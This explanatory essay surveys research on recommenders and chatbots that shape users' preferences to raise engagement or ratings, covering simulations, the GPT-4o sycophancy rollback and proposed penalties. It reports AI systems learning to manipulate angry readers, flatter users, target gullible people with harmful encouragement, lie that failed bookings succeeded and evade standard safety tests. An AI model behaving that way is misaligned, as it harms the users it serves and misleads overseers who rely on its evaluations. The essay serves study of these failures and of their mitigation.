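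Suppose a reader clicks on 50% of local news stories and 40% of stories written to make her angry. Each angry story she sees makes her two percentage points more likely to click on the next one, up to 80%. A recommender that maximizes only the chance of a click on the next story will show her local news and get about 50 clicks from 100 stories. A recommender that maximizes total clicks over all 100 will show her only angry stories, which get fewer clicks at first but about 76 in total. She may never have wanted to become an angrier reader, but the click count doesn't measure that.

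### Recommenders that change their audience

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether the training method determines if a system exploits its own influence. In their simplest test, a system repeatedly guesses two random numbers that both average zero. Guessing zero for both gives the lowest expected error in the current round. But if the system guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, and reduces the expected error in the next round by more than that if the first number's variance is above 0.25.

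Systems with ordinary training almost never learned to make their own task easier, but systems with population-based training often did. Population-based training runs many systems side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A system that has already made its task easier has a lower error when the systems are compared, so its behavior spreads through copying. Both training methods used the same measure of error.

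The researchers then simulated a news service with 20 recommenders. Showing readers a topic made them more interested in it, and readers who liked the top article used the service more. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed readers' interests faster and to a greater extent. When the two methods were compared at equal accuracy, population-based training produced more change only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that a recommender has to be fairly good before it can exploit its influence. The simulated readers changed because they were programmed to, so the experiment is evidence about training methods rather than real readers.

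Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each system to a different copy of the environment every round, so that some other system would benefit from its influence. This mostly worked in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies recommenders that plan ahead. In its simulations, users with certain tastes choose more predictably, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them. The paper values the content that users chose by their tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

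| Recommender's goal | Value by tastes at the time | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead without a penalty got the most engagement, but users' choices had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The penalized recommender was rewarded equally for all three kinds of value. It did best in the last two columns, since they were part of its goal, but kept users fairly engaged. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, although engagement was 30% lower (5.28 versus 7.49). They also acknowledge that they set up the simulation so that changing users' tastes would benefit the recommender.

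Evidence from real platforms is more mixed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The campaign changed what users engaged with, the recommender learned from this, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. So a recommender can make a temporary change in behavior last, though here the platform's staff started the change, not the recommender. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that large experiments on recommenders have reached opposite conclusions, and that some found no short-term effect on political attitudes. Nobody has yet shown that a real recommender shifts people's tastes as much as the simulated ones did.

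### Chatbots trained on simulated users

For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chatbot that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. The researchers wrote 28 scenarios with about 128,000 opening prompts, in which users asked for support with a personal problem, sought advice about something risky, discussed politics, or asked the chatbot to make a booking that was bound to fail. After each round, the researchers retrained the chatbot on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations.

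At first, every simulated user was willing to reward harmful answers. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and telling others that failed bookings had gone through. The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the personal-support scenarios reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from background information, such as signs that they were gullible, and gave the others appropriate advice.

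This kind of targeting raises ratings even when few users are susceptible. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users give a thumbs-up only for harmful encouragement, and the other 980 only for good advice. A chatbot would get 980 thumbs-up by giving everyone good advice and 20 by encouraging everyone, but it would get all 1,000 if it could tell the users apart. Its developer would see ratings rise by 2% compared with giving everyone good advice, and a reviewer who read 30 random conversations would have a 55% chance of seeing no harmful encouragement.

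Standard tests often failed to detect the harmful behavior, because the trained chatbots scored no worse than the original on toxicity and on sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Adding safety examples during training improved these scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. In the booking scenarios, using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of their trips instead.

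Williams and colleagues found similar behavior in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters. But they chose what the simulated users would reward, so their results show what a chatbot can learn from such feedback, not how common that feedback is. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives some evidence from real users of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations flagged as potentially disempowering them in ways they might regret. The problem affected a relatively small share of conversations, and the study didn't train a model on the ratings, but it suggests that real users sometimes give the kind of feedback Williams and colleagues simulated.

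A newer experiment suggests that a chatbot targets susceptible users only if it can tell who they are. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the emotional reactions of simulated users. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied their share from 0% to 50%. They then tested the chatbot on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers judge who was in the wrong in personal disputes, and counted how often it told people at fault that they weren't.

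The original chatbot reassured 34% of at-fault posters, and training it without validation-seeking users hardly changed that figure. Each ten-point increase in the percentage of validation-seeking users raised it by three or four percentage points. The chatbot also reassured more of the blameless posters and could still distinguish the two groups as well as before, so it had become more likely to side with any poster, at fault or not.

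Suppose at-fault users are equally likely to talk to the chatbot whether or not they want validation. Criticism gets an average reward of 0.4 from users who want validation and 0.7 from others, while reassurance gets 0.9 and 0.6. If the chatbot can't tell the two groups apart, reassuring everyone yields a higher average reward than criticizing everyone when more than a sixth of users want validation. The share was 24.6% in the standard set of simulated users that Zhang and colleagues started from.

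Asking the chatbot for honesty hardly helped. False reassurance rose by 11 percentage points among at-fault posters who asked it to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who didn't ask. When the researchers instead revealed users' goals during training, the chatbot mostly targeted particular users, as in the 2024 experiment. It reassured at least 96% of people who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with others.

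Both experiments used simulated users, who may not behave like people. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that flattery escalated in conversations with humans, as the model and the user each became more flattering in response to the other. With simulated users, the model became less flattering when the user became more flattering. A chatbot that behaves well with simulated users might therefore still end up in mutual flattery with real ones.

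### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time.

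The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. The company called this an early assessment and reported no comparison with a model trained without the ratings, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed.

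Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally gave good results, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions instead. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The user trial was a poor check on the training because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that had learned to flatter people for higher ratings would do well on those.

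OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when user trials go well.

The case confirms that a company can release a flattering model because users like it, but not that the model singled out susceptible people or changed anyone permanently. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimized for well-being, describes more worrying reports of people whose beliefs grew more detached from reality while a chatbot kept affirming them. Relatives said these people had come to treat ordinary supportive language as evidence for their beliefs. The reports don't establish how often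 this happens or whether these people would have got worse anyway.

Flattery can also come from feedback by people other than users. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the usual method, in which people compare answers and a reward model is trained to predict which they prefer. If people tend to prefer answers that accept their assumptions, the reward model gives agreement higher scores, and training the chatbot to raise its scores can make it agree even with false statements. The paper proposes keeping the chatbot as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce, without letting it become more sycophantic than it was before that training. This requires a good measure of sycophancy, and the chatbot may have been too agreeable to begin with.

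Other companies are more deliberate about training chatbots to increase use. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed characters for people to chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one-week randomized tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased use. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people chatted and 19.4% in how much active users chatted. Neither measure shows whether users were better off, and a week is too short to reveal gradual changes in them.

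Version 12 was the exception, as active users chatted 2.9% less even though a reward model trained on user conversations scored its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, had scored the new answers higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two rates as a warning. This helps them notice when a model's answers score well but don't appeal to users, but not when the answers appeal to users and are bad for them.

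### Taking away the reward for changing people

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Rewarding immediate reactions encourages flattery, and this change should reduce the kind that people soon tire of. But rewarding later reactions creates an incentive to change the people who will be reacting. If a reader who has seen 100 angry stories now clicks on 80% of the angry stories she is shown, she looks more satisfied than ever when judged by her current tastes, even though the earlier stories helped shape them.

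Carroll and colleagues' penalty addresses this by also valuing content according to the tastes people would otherwise have had. Suppose the reader's tastes would have stayed the same without the recommender. Angry stories earn 76 clicks by her current tastes and 40 by each of the other two standards, for a total of 156. Local news earns 50 by each of the three, for a total of 150, so the recommender would still show her angry stories. The two extra standards together count twice as much as current tastes here. They would have to count more than 2.6 times as much for the recommender to switch to local news.

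The penalty also requires a model of how people choose and how their tastes would develop under a recommender nobody has used yet. Carroll and colleagues trained such a model on simulated users' past choices. It correctly ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one, but it estimated the unpenalized one's total across the three standards at 7.17. The true total, which a real company would not see, was 3.36.

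Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose giving a system no credit at all for effects that pass through a person's changed state. Designers first identify a "delicate" part of the world, such as someone's political views, that is easy to manipulate and hard to set a goal for. If a is the system's action and Z is the delicate part, an ordinary system maximizes its expected reward

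U(a, Z after a).

Under the proposal, it maximizes

U(a, Z after a default action).

The system still gets credit for everything else its action achieves. In the reader's case, the calculation holds her interest in angry stories at 40%, so 100 of them are worth 40 clicks and local news is worth 50. The recommender therefore chooses local news, no matter how far ahead it plans.

The paper illustrates the idea with a robot fetching an ice cream. The long way round earns a reward of 1 and a shortcut earns 10, but someone is standing in the shortcut. An ordinary robot pushes the person into a river to get past. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the robot calculates the shortcut's value as if the person were still there, so it goes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the shortcut. The rule stops the robot from using the person as a means to its reward.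 It doesn't require the robot to keep the person where they are or to help them out of the river.

This approach assumes that designers know which parts of the world are delicate and can estimate what would have happened to them after the default action. Experiments generally can't show this beyond a single step, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. A system with no incentive to change people may still change them by accident. When Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, readers' interests still changed, but more slowly, and the recommendations were not meaningfully less accurate. Even random recommendations changed readers' interests somewhat, because the simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw.

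### Influence that people want

A rule against all influence would also forbid helpful influence. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision warning system for drivers, which works by making its own predictions false. They also point out that people can change their preferences for good reasons, such as new evidence. Support triggered by a burnout forecast is likewise meant to change the worker.

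Suppose a tired worker rates a workplace assistant out of 10 today and again tomorrow, and the assistant's reward comes from those ratings. It can praise her for working late or suggest that she take the evening off.

| Assistant's advice | Rating today | Rating tomorrow | Tomorrow's rating if she were still tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Take the evening off | 6 | 9 | 5 |

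An assistant that optimizes only for today's rating will tell her to keep working. One that counts both days' ratings will suggest rest, which scores 15 points, compared with 13 for working. But if the designers treat her tiredness as delicate, the assistant gets no credit for reducing it. Rest then scores only 11, so the assistant tells her to keep working. Penalizing the assistant for changing what would have happened without it has a similar drawback, because she would have stayed tired without the assistant.

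The designers could give the assistant credit for reducing her tiredness but not for changing her opinions, provided they can tell which has changed. If the assistant convinces her that exhaustion is a sign of success, she may also give it a 9 tomorrow. The designers therefore need a measure that doesn't depend on her opinion of the assistant, such as how long she slept or, over a longer period, her sickness absence. Comparing workers randomly given different versions of the assistant would show whether the assistant caused the change.

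An independent measure has to capture what matters to the worker, and it stays independent only while nobody uses it as a reward. An assistant rewarded for a worker's hours of sleep might persuade her to stop seeing friends in the evening. The measure also has to cover the people most likely to be harmed. Zhang and colleagues' test could reveal false reassurance because readers had judged the disputes without the chatbot's involvement, and because the results for at-fault posters were reported separately. An average over all conversations could easily have hidden the problem.

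Researchers disagree about how far designers should try to remove a prediction's influence on the behavior it predicts. Fybish and Susnjak describe two views that the philosopher Khosrowi distinguishes. The first is that predictions can change the world for the better, but this approach risks letting designers' values undermine a model's credibility. The second is that designers should try to cancel out the effects, which may mean giving up the benefits. Khosrowi finds neither view satisfactory.

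Asking people what they want doesn't fully settle the matter either. The tired worker might not want an evening off but be glad the next day that she took it. The reader might object to becoming angrier but enjoy the stories once she has. Both disapprove beforehand and approve afterwards, but most people would call the first influence help and the second manipulation. The worker's case is easier to defend because she is also less tired, which somebody can check without asking whether she liked the advice.
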